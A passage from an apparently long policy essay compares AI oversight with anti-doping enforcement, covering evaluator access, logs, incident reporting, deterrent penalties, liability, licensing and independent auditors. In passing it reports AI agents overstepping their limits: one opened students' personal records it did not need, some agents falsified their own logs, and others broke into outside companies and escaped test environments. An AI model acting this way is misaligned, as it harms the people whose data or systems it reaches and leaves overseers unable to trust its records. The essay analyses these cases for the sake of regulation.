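Comparing two companies is even harder. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' inconsistent methods make results difficult to compare, according to EconoTimes. She also said that the software around a model can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An evaluator who tests only the model may therefore underestimate what an agent built on it can do.

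Giving evaluators access creates a risk of leaks, especially when they work for several companies. Anthropic keeps the team's work separate from the rest of METR and withholds the design of its models partly for this reason. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense, and in May attackers searched METR's systems for weak points and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security.

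### Logs, incident reports and audits for adopters

Stationing evaluators in every bank, hospital and shop that uses an AI agent would be far too expensive, so inspectors will have to rely mainly on adopters' records, and many adopters keep poor ones. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) describes a university that hired her to audit an AI agent that handled students' general questions. The agent had started opening students' personal records, which it did not need. Engineers discovered this from the access logs and fixed it, but no rule required them to report it, and nobody recorded it as an incident. August writes that most organisations she audits have no record of such near misses.

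For the loan agent, a useful log would list every record it opened, every tool it used, its decision, and the name of any employee who checked that decision. The bank could still leave things out, but an auditor can look for gaps by comparing the log with records that the bank does not control. If the tax office counted 600 requests from the agent on a day when the bank logged 550, the bank has to explain the other 50. Inspectors do much the same when they compare a data centre's declared work with its power use.

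The developer of the underlying model may also keep a log, but customers often don't want it to. Anthropic began keeping 30 days of activity data for its most capable models to detect misuse. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes an alternative that Anthropic later offered businesses. The data stay in the customer's own storage, and automatic warnings go to the customer, not Anthropic. This protects the privacy of loan applicants, but if the bank itself is breaking the rules, only its own employees see the warnings.

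Incident reports can reach outsiders sooner than an audit. The EU's AI Act will require those who build or use high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but August notes that this duty does not begin until December 2027. Even then, it would not cover a near miss like the university's. She proposes requiring developers to register frontier models before release and report incidents within a fixed time, and having independent audits cover their test environments. A 72-hour limit, for example, would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government about the Medicare intrusion by 15 August, three days after its security team recorded it, instead of four weeks later.

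California already requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law's definition mostly covers incidents that kill or injure someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If an agent breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone, the developer may not have to report it.

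The number of reports is a poor measure of safety because, like a country's rate of positive doping tests, it also rises when people look harder for problems. A bank that reports ten near misses a year may have a worse agent than a bank that reports none, or it may examine its logs more carefully. If a regulator counted every report against the bank that filed it, banks would soon file fewer.

Procurement checks take place before an adopter starts using a system. The bank could ask the developer for test results and a list of past incidents, and use the contract to require it to report new ones. Customers can also have to give information to the developer. Under the reseller Carahsoft's terms, government customers must answer Anthropic's reasonable questions about who they are and how they use its services. The same terms leave the customer to decide where a person should review the results,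 so the supplier does not promise to check that anyone does. A check at purchase also misses later changes, such as a new version of the model, so the bank would have to repeat its tests after each update.

### Comparison with doping controls

When investigators discover a new way that AI agents cheat, they can search stored logs for it, as sports laboratories searched stored urine samples for the steroid THG. Searching a log does not use it up, so investigators can check it now and again when they have a better method. This is possible only while the log is kept. Sports officials can retest a sample for up to ten years, while Anthropic's standard retention period for its most capable models is 30 days.

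Sport has a clear advantage because a laboratory holds the evidence, and athletes normally cannot reach their samples there. A bank can edit its own log, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified theirs. Later changes could be detected with a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes completely if anyone alters the file. If the bank sent a regulator the hash of its log every evening, the hash would reveal nothing about the applicants, but the regulator could later use it to check whether the log had changed. It would not show whether the log was complete and accurate when the bank made it.

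Continuous monitoring of an agent resembles an athlete's biological passport, because both compare current readings with a normal range. If the loan agent usually opens six records per application, a monitor could flag a case in which it opens fifteen. The university's agent would probably have triggered such a monitor as soon as it opened a student's file. False alarms are a bigger problem than in sport because the monitor checks far more cases. With 10,000 applications a day, a range that includes 99% of normal cases produces about 100 false alarms daily. The normal range is also less stable for agents. An athlete's natural blood values change slowly, but a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the range then has to be measured again.

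Informants may be even more valuable for AI than for sport, because large training runs involve many people. Baker and colleagues suggest programmes that would let staff report violations confidentially to inspectors without making trade secrets public. California's law on frontier models bars developers from punishing employees responsible for managing critical safety risks for reporting a serious danger, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Such laws do little to protect an engineer whose own government is behind the violation and who might face prison for talking to foreign inspectors.

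Suppose that 200 employees know about a secret training run and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 98%. With 20 employees, it is 33%. The true chances are probably lower, because colleagues have common loyalties and often own stock in the company. The chances may also fall as AI systems take over more of the research and fewer people need to know what a developer is doing. At companies that adopt AI, the number of people who know about a risky use is often already small. For example, only two or three engineers may know that a bank has switched off a safeguard in its loan agent, and they may have done it themselves.

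## Penalties large enough to deter

A bank that switches off a safeguard in its loan agent gains speed every day, but pays a penalty only if somebody finds out. Let *G* be its gain from the violation, *q* the detection probability and *F* the penalty. If the bank keeps its gain even when caught, the penalty deters it only if

*qF* > *G*.

If detection also cancels the gain, as when an athlete loses a medal, the violator keeps *G* only with probability 1 − *q*. The condition is then

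*qF* > (1 − *q*)*G*.

In the model with five rivals, each gained 4 by adopting hazardous AI. With *G* = 4, the penalty has to exceed these amounts:

| Detection probability | Violator keeps the gain | Detection cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 80 | 76 |

Cancelling the gain always reduces the necessary penalty by *G*. That is a large share of the penalty when detection is likely, but a small share when most violators escape. If an athlete discounts the future by 10% a year, a penalty that arrives after eight years, as it can with retested samples, has to be more than twice as large as an immediate one to deter equally well.

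The formula also assumes that violators care only about average gains and losses. In *Doping in sport*, Mohan, Ng and Hazari (2005) concluded that fixed fines and bans are more likely to deter athletes who dislike risk than those indifferent to it, and more likely to deter poorer athletes than richer ones. Similarly, a fine that ruins a small bank may be a minor expense for a large one.

### Penalties in a contest

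Haugen (2004), in *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game*, modelled two equally good athletes who compete for a prize, *a*. If both stay clean or both dope, each wins half the time. If only one dopes, he wins for certain. Each user expects to lose *qF* through detection but keeps any prize he has won:

| | B stays clean | B dopes |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays clean** | *a*/2, *a*/2 | 0, *a* − *qF* |
| **A dopes** | *a* − *qF*, 0 | *a*/2 − *qF*, *a*/2 − *qF* |

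Whatever B does, doping adds *a*/2 to A's average winnings, so both athletes dope unless the expected penalty, *qF*, is greater than *a*/2. With a prize of 8, the gain is 4, and at a detection probability of 0.05 the penalty has to exceed 80, or ten times the prize. A penalty of 40 would leave both athletes worse off than no penalty, because they would still dope and each would earn an average of 2 instead of 4. Haugen warned that weak anti-doping work can harm athletes in this way, and doubted that better testing was the most efficient remedy.

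In *The doping dilemma is not the only dilemma in sport*, Haugen (2023) pointed out that training fits the same model, with the cost of training in place of the expected penalty. Officials therefore cannot use the model to decide which efforts to punish. He also argued that ordinary markets often escape the dilemma because their profits are too small. That seems doubtful, since the dilemma requires only that each firm covers its costs when both invest. If the prize is 8 and investing costs 3.9, two firms that both invest earn 0.1 each, but either would earn less by stopping alone.

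Some athletes also care about winning fairly. Eber (2008), in *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game Reconsidered*, showed that norms of fair play can turn Haugen's game into an assurance game. Suppose guilt lowers an athlete's payoff by 3 when he dopes and beats a clean opponent, but he feels no guilt about beating a doped one. His gain from doping is then 1 against a clean opponent and 4 against a doped one. An expected penalty of 2 would keep a clean sport clean, but would not clean up a sport in which everyone dopes.

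*The Economics of Doping* (Berentsen, 2002) models athletes of unequal ability who face tests that sometimes accuse clean athletes. A uniform penalty has to be high enough to deter the underdog from doping, but low enough that she will still compete despite the risk of a false positive. Sometimes no penalty meets both conditions. Suppose the prize is 100, and a poor test catches 5% of users and wrongly accuses 2% of clean athletes. The underdog wins 10% of clean contests, or 50% if she alone dopes. An athlete who tests positive loses the prize, which goes to the opponent if he tests negative. The penalty has to exceed about 1,230 to stop her from doping, but if it is above about 580, she is better off staying out than competing clean.

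Berentsen proposed a larger penalty for the winner than for the loser, who might pay nothing. A clean underdog then has little to fear from a false positive, because she rarely finishes first. In the example, a penalty of about 1,600 for the winner alone is enough to deter her, and neither athlete would withdraw until the penalty reached about 4,900. Berentsen also found that penalties based on rank can require fewer tests, although a legal limit on the winner's penalty may reduce this advantage.

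A regulator could apply the same idea to banks by linking fines to the customers they gained while breaking the rule. It would work less well for developers of dangerous models. A small developer can cause a catastrophe without leading the market, so it should not escape a penalty because of its low rank.

### When organisers prefer not to know

Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp (2016), in *Nobody’s Innocent*, added customers to the game, meaning spectators, sponsors and broadcasters. The organiser chooses whether to test without knowing whether the athlete has doped. In one of their examples, the organiser has these payoffs:

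| | Organiser tests | Organiser does not test |
|---|---|---|
| **Athlete is clean** | 6 | 7 |
| **Athlete dopes, and customers would forgive a scandal** | 8 | 5 |
| **Athlete dopes, and customers would leave after a scandal** | 4 | 5 |

If customers forgive scandals, the organiser wants to test when doping is likely, and athletes dope a quarter of the time. If customers leave after scandals, the organiser earns 1 unit more by not testing, whatever the athlete does, so it never tests and athletes always dope. Longer bans then make no difference, because nobody is caught. The threat of losing customers is realistic, since German public television stopped its live coverage of the 2007 Tour de France after a German rider tested positive.

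Buechel and colleagues recommend publishing all tests, including negative ones, so that customers can also leave organisers who don't test. In the example, a one-in-four chance of losing customers for not testing is enough to make testing worthwhile. Publication is necessary to stop doping in this model, but it isn't sufficient, because customers who enjoy the sport may stay anyway.

AI developers have a similar conflict of interest because they monitor their own agents. If customers cancel their contracts whenever a developer reports an incident, the developer has a reason to look less carefully. The bank could instead write a contract that punishes concealment more than the incident itself. Suppose a reported incident costs the developer 2 in lost business. If the bank has a 5% chance of discovering a concealed incident, the penalty for concealment must exceed 40 to make reporting the better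 choice.

### Baseball's tests and suspensions

Major League Baseball increased its penalties for drug use in several steps, so its records offer some evidence of the penalties' effect. The players' union had long opposed random testing, but in 2002 it agreed to anonymous tests without penalties in 2003. Mandatory testing would begin in 2004 if at least 5% of players tested positive. *Report to the Commissioner of Baseball of an Independent Investigation* (Mitchell, 2007) reports 96 positives in 1,369 tests. The union disputed 13 of them, but the other 83 still made up 6.1% of the tests.

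Now I Know's *The Baseball Steroid Testing Loophole of 2003* recounts that many clean players hoped positive tests would reach the 5% threshold, and that some considered refusing the test because a refusal counted as a positive. Like hockey players voting for a helmet rule, they wanted a rule that would bind everyone.

The penalties for steroids then rose as follows:

| From | First positive test | Second positive test |
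|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Treatment | 15-day suspension or a fine |
| 2005 | 10-day suspension | 30-day suspension |
| 2006 | 50-game suspension | 100-game suspension |
| 2014 | 80-game suspension | 162-game suspension, a full season |

Since 2006 a third positive test has led to a permanent ban.

In 2004, only 12 of 1,133 tests (1.1%) were undisputed positives. In another 27, either the union disputed the result or the player might have taken a supplement that was still allowed. Including these would raise the rate to 3.4%, still well below that of 2003. No player faced suspension for a first positive test that year, so the prospect of being identified may have mattered more than the size of the penalty.

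Part of the fall probably came from players changing drugs. Baseball Prospectus reports that 73 of the 96 positives in 2003 involved nandrolone, but only one did in 2004. Nandrolone can remain detectable for up to 18 months, and players could have produced the same results by switching to drugs that leave the body faster, though Baseball Prospectus saw the results as evidence that testing worked. Mitchell found that some players switched to human growth hormone because urine tests could not detect it.

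The minor leagues provide a longer series. The commissioner could impose testing there without the union's consent, and began in 2001:

| Year | Share of tests positive | Change in penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 9.1% | First positive leads to treatment |
| 2002 | 4.8% | |
| 2003 | 3.6% | |
| 2004 | 1.6% | First positive leads to suspension |
| 2005 | 1.8% | |
| 2006 | 0.36% | First suspension is 50 games |

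More than half of the total fall came before players risked suspension for a first positive test. The drop in 2006 is better evidence for long suspensions, because the rate had hardly changed the year before. But no comparison group faced lower penalties, and these players could also switch to growth hormone.

Positive tests are now extremely rare in the major leagues. *MLB, MLBPA release annual drug testing results* (2025) reports two positives in 11,700 tests. A low number can be misleading, as it was in 2013, the year of the Florida clinic scandal. Anderson's *Independent program administrator issues annual report* lists eight positives that led to discipline that year, all for stimulants, while the league punished 13 other players on evidence other than tests.

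A suspension may also leave a player with most of what he gained from doping. A player on $2 million a year who misses 80 of 162 games loses about $1 million. If he had a 20% chance of being caught, his expected loss was $200,000, apart from any damage to his reputation, and a better contract can be worth far more. Jhonny Peralta accepted a 50-game suspension in the clinic case and signed a four-year contract for $53 million a few months later, though nobody can tell how much of that, if any, he owed to drugs.

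The programme also depends on the union's continued consent. Associated Press' *MLB, union suspend drug testing following lapse of agreement* (2026) reports that testing stopped after the drug agreement expired on 1 December, along with the players' general labour contract. Testing also stopped for about three months in the winter of 2021–22. Only 935 off-season tests took place that year, compared with 2,106 the year after. Even long suspensions do little to deter a player from using a drug during such a gap if it will leave his body before testing resumes.

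### Why penalties cannot rise without limit

Officials who find it hard to catch violators may be tempted to punish the few they catch more severely. The economist Maennig estimated that the anti-doping system costs $228 million a year or more for about 270,000 tests, which is over $800 per test, while a longer ban costs officials almost nothing.

Courts and arbitrators have reduced or struck down severe penalties. In 1992 baseball's commissioner banned the pitcher Steve Howe for life over repeated cocaine use, and arbitrators reduced the ban to the rest of that season. In 2011 the Court of Arbitration for Sport struck down an Olympic rule that kept athletes out of the next Games if they had served a doping ban of more than six months. The following year it rejected Britain's lifetime Olympic ban for dopers. The court objected that both rules added a penalty the World Anti-Doping Code did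 not contain.

International bans are still much longer than baseball's. In September 2026, the International Testing Agency's *The ITA reports that baseball player Jeffrey Ibarra has been sanctioned* announced a six-year ban for a Mexican player. But even long bans can be too weak to deter doping when detection is unlikely. If an athlete has a 5% chance of a four-year ban, he expects to lose 0.2 years of income. Doping may easily be worth more than that to him, and an athlete about to retire has even less to lose.

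Severe penalties also do more harm to innocent people who are wrongly accused. In the earlier example with 10,000 athletes, 10% of whom doped, the test wrongly accused nine. If each of them received a penalty of 80, their total loss would be 720, compared with 90 if better detection allowed a penalty of 10.

False positives also weaken deterrence, because athletes who stay clean may be punished anyway. If the test wrongly accuses a share *f* of clean athletes, the condition for deterrence becomes (*q* − *f*)*F* > *G* when violators keep their gain. With *G* = 4 and *q* = 0.05, a false-positive rate of 2% raises the necessary penalty from 80 to about 133. Judges may also demand stronger proof before imposing such a penalty, which lowers *q* further.

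### Fines and market access in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models for breaking the AI Act. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. A smaller company could in principle pay a much larger share of its turnover.

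For a developer with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine is €900 million. If the developer has a 20% chance of being caught and would keep its gain even if caught, the expected fine is at most €180 million, which deters only violations worth less than that. For a company worth €1 trillion, roughly the valuation at which OpenAI and Anthropic plan to go public, a violation that increased its value by 0.1% would be worth €1 billion, more than the maximum fine even if detection were certain.

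The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which could cost the developer more. If the same developer made a fifth of its sales in the EU, losing that market for a year would cost it €6 billion in revenue. But a restriction would also hurt customers such as the bank, which may have built its loan agent on the model, so developers may doubt that the Commission would use this power except for a serious violation. A threat to restrict one model until its developer fixes a particular fault would be more credible.

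The first cases may soon test these powers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open as early as December, over agents that broke into Hugging Face and three other companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Some argue that its research exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped. If they are right, companies can expect no fine under the Act for such incidents, however high the maximum. OpenAI may have a further argument, because the attack on Hugging Face happened in July, before the Commission's powers took effect.

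### Liability and insurance

A company can be fined only for breaking a rule, whereas liability makes it pay for the harm it causes, so liability can work even where regulators have not worked out which safeguards to require. If the bank had to compensate every business its agent wrongly refused, it would have a reason to check refusals carefully, provided the applicants could find out what happened and prove it.

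Liability deters too little when the harm could exceed the company's assets. Suppose a developer has assets of $10 billion, and its model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. A safeguard that reduces that chance to 0.1% would save society an average of $900 million, but the developer only $90 million, because it can't lose more than it owns. If the safeguard costs $200 million, the developer will skip it. A larger fine would not change this, since the developer could not pay it.

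Compulsory insurance can reduce the problem, because victims can also claim against the insurer's assets and the developer pays premiums before any accident. Developers save money by being careful if the insurer can check their safeguards and charges less for safer systems, but insurance can make them less careful if everyone pays the same premium. Insurers also have little data on rare AI disasters, and would probably limit what they pay for a single event.

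Maennig proposed higher fines for athletes, with part of their income held back to cover them. A similar rule for AI could hold back part of executives' pay for several years and cancel it after a serious violation. This would penalize the managers who took the risk, even those who may have already left, whereas a fine on the company falls mainly on its shareholders. The withheld pay would still not cover the damage from a catastrophe.

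Some harm is also impossible to reverse. If a developer publishes an open model that helps people make a biological weapon, a fine cannot recall the copies already downloaded. Compensation cannot restore the lives lost in an attack, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no court to award it. A penalty for such harm is useful only if it deters the violation, and it may not deter a company that underestimates the danger.

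### When a tax or a licence works better

A tax applies whether or not anything goes wrong, so it suits activities that regulators can easily measure and that do small, predictable harm many times over. In the five-rival model, each use of hazardous AI does harm worth 1 to each of the other four rivals, or 0.2 with the safeguard. A tax equal to the total harm would be 4 without the safeguard and 0.8 with it. A rival that dropped the safeguard would pay 3.2 more in tax, so it would gain only if it took customers worth more than 3.5 from the others, compared with 0.3 without the tax.

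A lower tax rate for companies that use the safeguard works only if the tax authority can verify who uses it. Otherwise, companies can claim the lower rate dishonestly, and the tax needs its own inspections and penalties. A tax on computing power would be easier to collect, but it would be as high for a harmless medical model as for a dangerous model of the same size.

A tax is also risky when harm increases suddenly beyond some level. If the government sets the tax slightly too low, developers may pay it and exceed that level. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that limits on quantity tend to work better than prices when a small excess can do great harm.

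A licence is one way to enforce such a limit, because a developer needs approval before it trains or releases a model. Several US proposals would let a new regulator block dangerous models. Licensing suits harm that is irreversible or too large to compensate, and it requires the developer to show that its safeguards work. A developer could still ignore the requirement, but a large unlicensed training run would be harder to hide than a missing safeguard.

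Licensing has drawbacks even when every developer complies. If a regulator refuses or delays a safe model, the public goes without the model's benefits, and an expensive application process favours large developers over small ones. The regulator also has to judge safety in advance, which neither developers nor outside evaluators can yet do reliably. For the bank's loan agent, whose mistakes are mostly limited and correctable, required safeguards with inspections and liability would probably be less burdensome than a licence for every new version. The case for licensing is stronger for a frontier model whose first serious failure could be catastrophic.

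## Who enforces the rules and how enforcers fail

Licences, fines and bans work only if someone is able and willing to enforce them. Until 1999, enforcing anti-doping rules was mostly the job of the international sports federations. They also staged the championships, sold the television rights and sought sponsors, which gave them a reason not to search thoroughly for doping.

Federations that did want to catch athletes who doped had few means. They could not search a car or a doctor's office, and each had its own list of banned drugs and its own penalties. Strict enforcement could also be expensive. In 1992 an American court ordered the international athletics federation to pay $27.3 million to the runner Butch Reynolds, who disputed a positive test. A higher court threw out the award two years later, but a smaller federation could hardly have risked such a case.

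The Festina affair began on 8 July 1998, three days before the Tour de France, when French customs officers stopped an employee of the Festina team and found hundreds of doses of EPO and other drugs in his car. Police then searched hotels and questioned riders, while the sport's own tests during the race found nothing. The organisers expelled Festina, other teams left in protest, and fewer than 100 of the 189 starters reached Paris.

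In February 1999 the International Olympic Committee (IOC) called a conference in Lausanne and proposed a new anti-doping agency under its own leadership. Several governments refused to accept IOC control of it. The compromise was the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), a private foundation under Swiss law whose board seats are split equally between the Olympic movement and governments. The IOC paid the whole budget at first, and since 2002 each side has been responsible for half.

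Most governments cannot bind themselves to a private foundation's rules, so in 2005 they adopted a treaty through UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation. The more than 190 states that have joined promise to support the principles of the Code, for example by restricting the supply of drugs and helping to pay for tests. The treaty also endorses the equal split of WADA's costs, but it gives WADA no practical way to make a state pay.

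The split was meant to prevent either side from controlling the agency. It works less well when both want the same thing, since federations want popular champions and governments want medals.

### Cycling and Lance Armstrong

Armstrong won his first Tour in 1999, a year after the Festina affair. Some of his samples from that race contained traces of a banned corticosteroid. His team afterwards produced a prescription for a skin cream, and the International Cycling Union (UCI) accepted it, although UCI rules required riders to declare such treatment in advance. In 2005 the French newspaper L'Équipe linked six of his stored 1999 samples to EPO. The UCI commissioned a Dutch lawyer to investigate, and he cleared Armstrong and criticised the testing laboratory and WADA.

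The US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) gets most of its money from the American government and Olympic committee, so it did not depend on cycling's income. It charged Armstrong in June 2012. He sued to stop the case, lost, and chose not to contest the charges. USADA banned him for life and cancelled his results since August 1998. In October it published its evidence, including testimony from 26 people, 11 of them former teammates. The UCI had argued that it had jurisdiction over the case, but within two weeks it accepted the decision and took away his seven Tour titles.

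A new UCI president then set up an independent commission, which reported in March 2015. It found no proof that Armstrong's donations to the UCI, which totaled about $125,000, had paid for hiding a positive test. But it found that the UCI's leaders had protected him and bent their rules for him. In 2009 they let him return to racing before he had been available for testing for the required six months. Armstrong's lawyers had helped draft the report that cleared him. The commission also found that the UCI had tried for years to contain doping rather than end it, because it saw scandals as the main threat to the sport.

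The commission was limited because the UCI paid for it and it could not compel anyone to testify. The more lasting change was that the UCI handed its testing to a separate foundation and then, in 2021, to the International Testing Agency.

### Russia's state-run scheme

Vitaly Stepanov, who worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, began writing to the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) in 2010. WADA had no power to investigate inside a country, and passing his account to the Russian agency would have exposed him. A WADA investigator eventually put him and his wife, the runner Yuliya Stepanova, in touch with a reporter at the German broadcaster ARD, which aired their evidence in December 2014.

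A World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) commission confirmed systematic doping in Russian athletics in November 2015. It also found that the head of the Moscow laboratory, Grigory Rodchenkov, had destroyed 1,417 samples that WADA had asked him to keep. The international athletics federation suspended Russia, but some of the federation's own leaders were involved. In 2020 a French court convicted its former president, Lamine Diack, of corruption over a scheme in which Russian athletes paid to have their doping cases delayed or covered up.

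Rodchenkov fled to the United States and in May 2016 described the scheme to the New York Times. WADA asked Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to check his account. In two reports that year, McLaren concluded that more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 sports had taken part or benefited. The Moscow laboratory reported positive tests to the deputy sports minister, who decided whether to "save" the athlete. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, staff passed bottles through a hole in the laboratory wall at night. Security officers opened the supposedly tamper-proof caps, and others replaced the urine. McLaren's experts found scratches inside the caps, and two samples from women contained male DNA.

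WADA wanted Russia excluded from the 2016 Olympics in Rio, but the IOC left the decision to each sport's federation, and about 270 Russians competed. The IOC later banned 43 Russians over doping at the Sochi Games. Of the 39 whose appeals the Court of Arbitration for Sport decided in February 2018, 28 won, because evidence of a doping scheme did not prove that each of them had taken part.

In 2018 WADA readmitted the Russian agency on condition that Moscow hand over the laboratory's database. WADA already had a copy from a whistleblower. When the official version arrived in January 2019, investigators compared the two and found that someone had deleted positive results and planted messages to make Rodchenkov look like an extortionist. WADA banned Russia's flag, anthem and officials from major events for four years. In December 2020 the court agreed that the Russian authorities had altered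 the data, but it cut the ban to two years and eased its terms. At the Tokyo Olympics the next summer, Russians competed under the initials of their Olympic committee and won 71 medals.

### The 23 Chinese swimmers

At a national meet in Shijiazhuang in early January 2021, China's anti-doping agency, CHINADA, took 60 urine samples. Twenty-eight of them, from 23 swimmers, contained trimetazidine, a banned heart drug. CHINADA concluded that the swimmers had eaten contaminated food at their hotel, and it did not suspend anyone or announce the results. WADA reviewed the file and did not appeal. The public learned of the case in April 2024 from the New York Times and ARD, which found that the group included nearly half of China's swimming team in Tokyo and that several had won medals (Hong Kong Free Press, *Chinese swimmers who competed in Tokyo Olympics failed doping tests*, 2024).

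WADA says in its defence that it had no evidence that could win an appeal. The concentrations of the drug were low. The swimmers came from different parts of China but had stayed in the same hotel, where Chinese investigators reported traces of the drug in the kitchen. Some swimmers who gave several samples alternated between positive and negative results, which did not fit deliberate use. Outside lawyers advised WADA against an appeal, and the pandemic ruled out an inspection in China. WADA also argued that publicity would have damaged athletes who had done nothing wrong.

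Critics object most strongly to the procedure. USADA argued that the rules required the swimmers' disqualification from the meet even if their food was contaminated, and that the swimmers they beat never received their rightful places. Manila Bulletin's *Lawyer says Chinese doping case handled reasonably* notes that the authorities took on proving the athletes' innocence, which the rules leave to the athletes. Nobody has explained how a prescription heart drug got into a hotel kitchen.

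WADA chose a Swiss prosecutor, Eric Cottier, to review its handling of the Chinese swimmers case. Cottier found no bias towards China and considered WADA's decision not to appeal reasonable (*Investigation report in relation to 28 positive tests for Trimetazidine*, 2024). He also found that CHINADA had broken the rules, in particular by not provisionally suspending the swimmers (*Final Report on Chinese Doping Cases Casts Blame on CHINADA*, Swimming World), and he criticised WADA for failing to challenge CHINADA about this (*Investigator backs WADA’s handling of Chinese swimmers case*, Business Recorder, 2024). A legal analysis written before his review had also judged WADA's approach not unreasonable (*WADA’s interim Cottier Report and a World Aquatics audit*, LawInSport).

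The evidence of contamination seems good enough to make WADA's decision defensible, but no court has tested it. An appeal in 2021 would have put both sides' evidence before arbitrators, even if WADA had lost. WADA did appeal in the later case of Erriyon Knighton, an American sprinter who tested positive for a steroid in March 2024. A US tribunal blamed contaminated oxtail and USADA accepted the ruling, but WADA and World Athletics each appealed and won a four-year ban. *US sprinter Knighton loses appeal, four-year ban upheld* (张, 2026) reports that the Swiss Federal Tribunal has now rejected Knighton's challenge to the ban. Knighton was a single athlete, while the earlier case involved 23 in the same hotel, so the different treatment does not prove a double standard. But WADA will find it harder to convince people of this because it did not publish the earlier case.

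### Enforcement on unpaid dues

The United States responded by withholding its dues, beginning with $3.6 million for 2024. By November 2026 it owed $11.4 million, according to Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026). Its unpaid dues for 2026, almost $4 million, are about 7.6% of WADA's budget for that year. Because the Olympic movement matches what governments pay, WADA could lose an equal amount from it, bringing the total loss to about 15%. Russia hasn't paid either, and blames sanctions and a bank in Luxembourg that may have frozen one of its transfers.

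WADA has cut research, left posts empty and moved meetings online, although its board approved an 8.5% larger budget for 2027. Carveth reports that WADA's risk committee now considers finances the agency's greatest risk. A government can withhold money to demand reform, or to protect its own dopers. After three years, the American boycott has weakened WADA but has not changed the outcome for the swimmers.

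Relations have not improved. Speaking in Beijing in June 2026, WADA's president, Witold Bańka, urged the American authorities to keep up with international standards, according to *'Zero-tolerance' stance held up as model* (相, 2026), an article in the state-run China Daily. *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (相, 2026) reports that WADA's executive committee approved a new rule over American objections. From January 2027, a host country's agency may no longer plan tests or select athletes for them at the Olympics. The United States hosts the next Summer Games, in 2028. The rule removes an obvious conflict of interest, but it would not by itself have stopped the swaps at Sochi, which happened in the laboratory.

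### Separating promotion from policing

In both cycling and Russia, the people who were supposed to punish athletes also wanted them to win. Governments have a similar conflict over AI. The US government tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, whose main task is to help American business. When the administration renamed the centre in 2025, it also told CAISI to guard American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation. The Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director under a June 2026 draft law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also belongs to a ministry that promotes the AI industry.

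The United States has separated promotion from regulation before. The Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until Congress split the agency in 1974. But an agency with no interest in an industry's success may reject too many products, because it gets blamed for accidents and gets no credit for useful products. An AI law would therefore need to make the regulator consider benefits as well. Separation also can't remove a government's wish to stay ahead of other countries.

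### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Embedded evaluators depend on the companies in a different way, as possible future employers. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) compares evaluators that no government requires to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. Karpf expects many of these evaluators to end up working for the companies. By his figures, Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator who earns a fifth of that gives up $960,000 over three years by not taking one.

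METR has had a policy of accepting free access and computing credits from developers for its evaluations, but no payment, which answers part of this criticism. By contrast, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the six companies in September's White House accord will each hire their own safety auditor by 31 December, with no penalty for missing the date. With so few possible clients, an auditor that loses one over a harsh report may lose a large part of its income.

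An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, suggests a remedy. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less. Repeat checks would settle fewer disputes about AI, because a model's safety is harder to measure than smoke, but random assignment and central payment would still remove the auditor's reason to please the client.

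A compulsory levy on developers could finance such a fund, and it would not depend, as WADA does, on governments that may stop paying. The levy works only if companies cannot choose who receives it. The US Office of Thrift Supervision drew its funding from fees on the lenders it supervised. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to it from another regulator in 2007, and Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis.

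Government evaluators would not need to please clients, but they need money and staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* recommends special hiring rules, competitive pay and sustained funding for an expanded CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Supporters of private verifiers reply that nobody yet knows how to test a model adequately. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that a licensed private sector would attract the money and talent to develop such tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation would accept private assessors later, if the government approves them and keeps the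 final authority to act.

### Second laboratories, appeals and informants

The Moscow laboratory could hide positives because no other laboratory saw the samples. If it hid 300, and officials had sent a random 2% of all samples abroad for a second analysis, the chance that at least one hidden positive went abroad would have been 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰, or 99.8%. Retesting a small share of samples is therefore likely to include a hidden positive when a laboratory hides many. A frontier developer releases only a handful of models a year, so a random 2% would usually include none. A second evaluator would have to test every model and confirm that it had the same model as the first evaluator.

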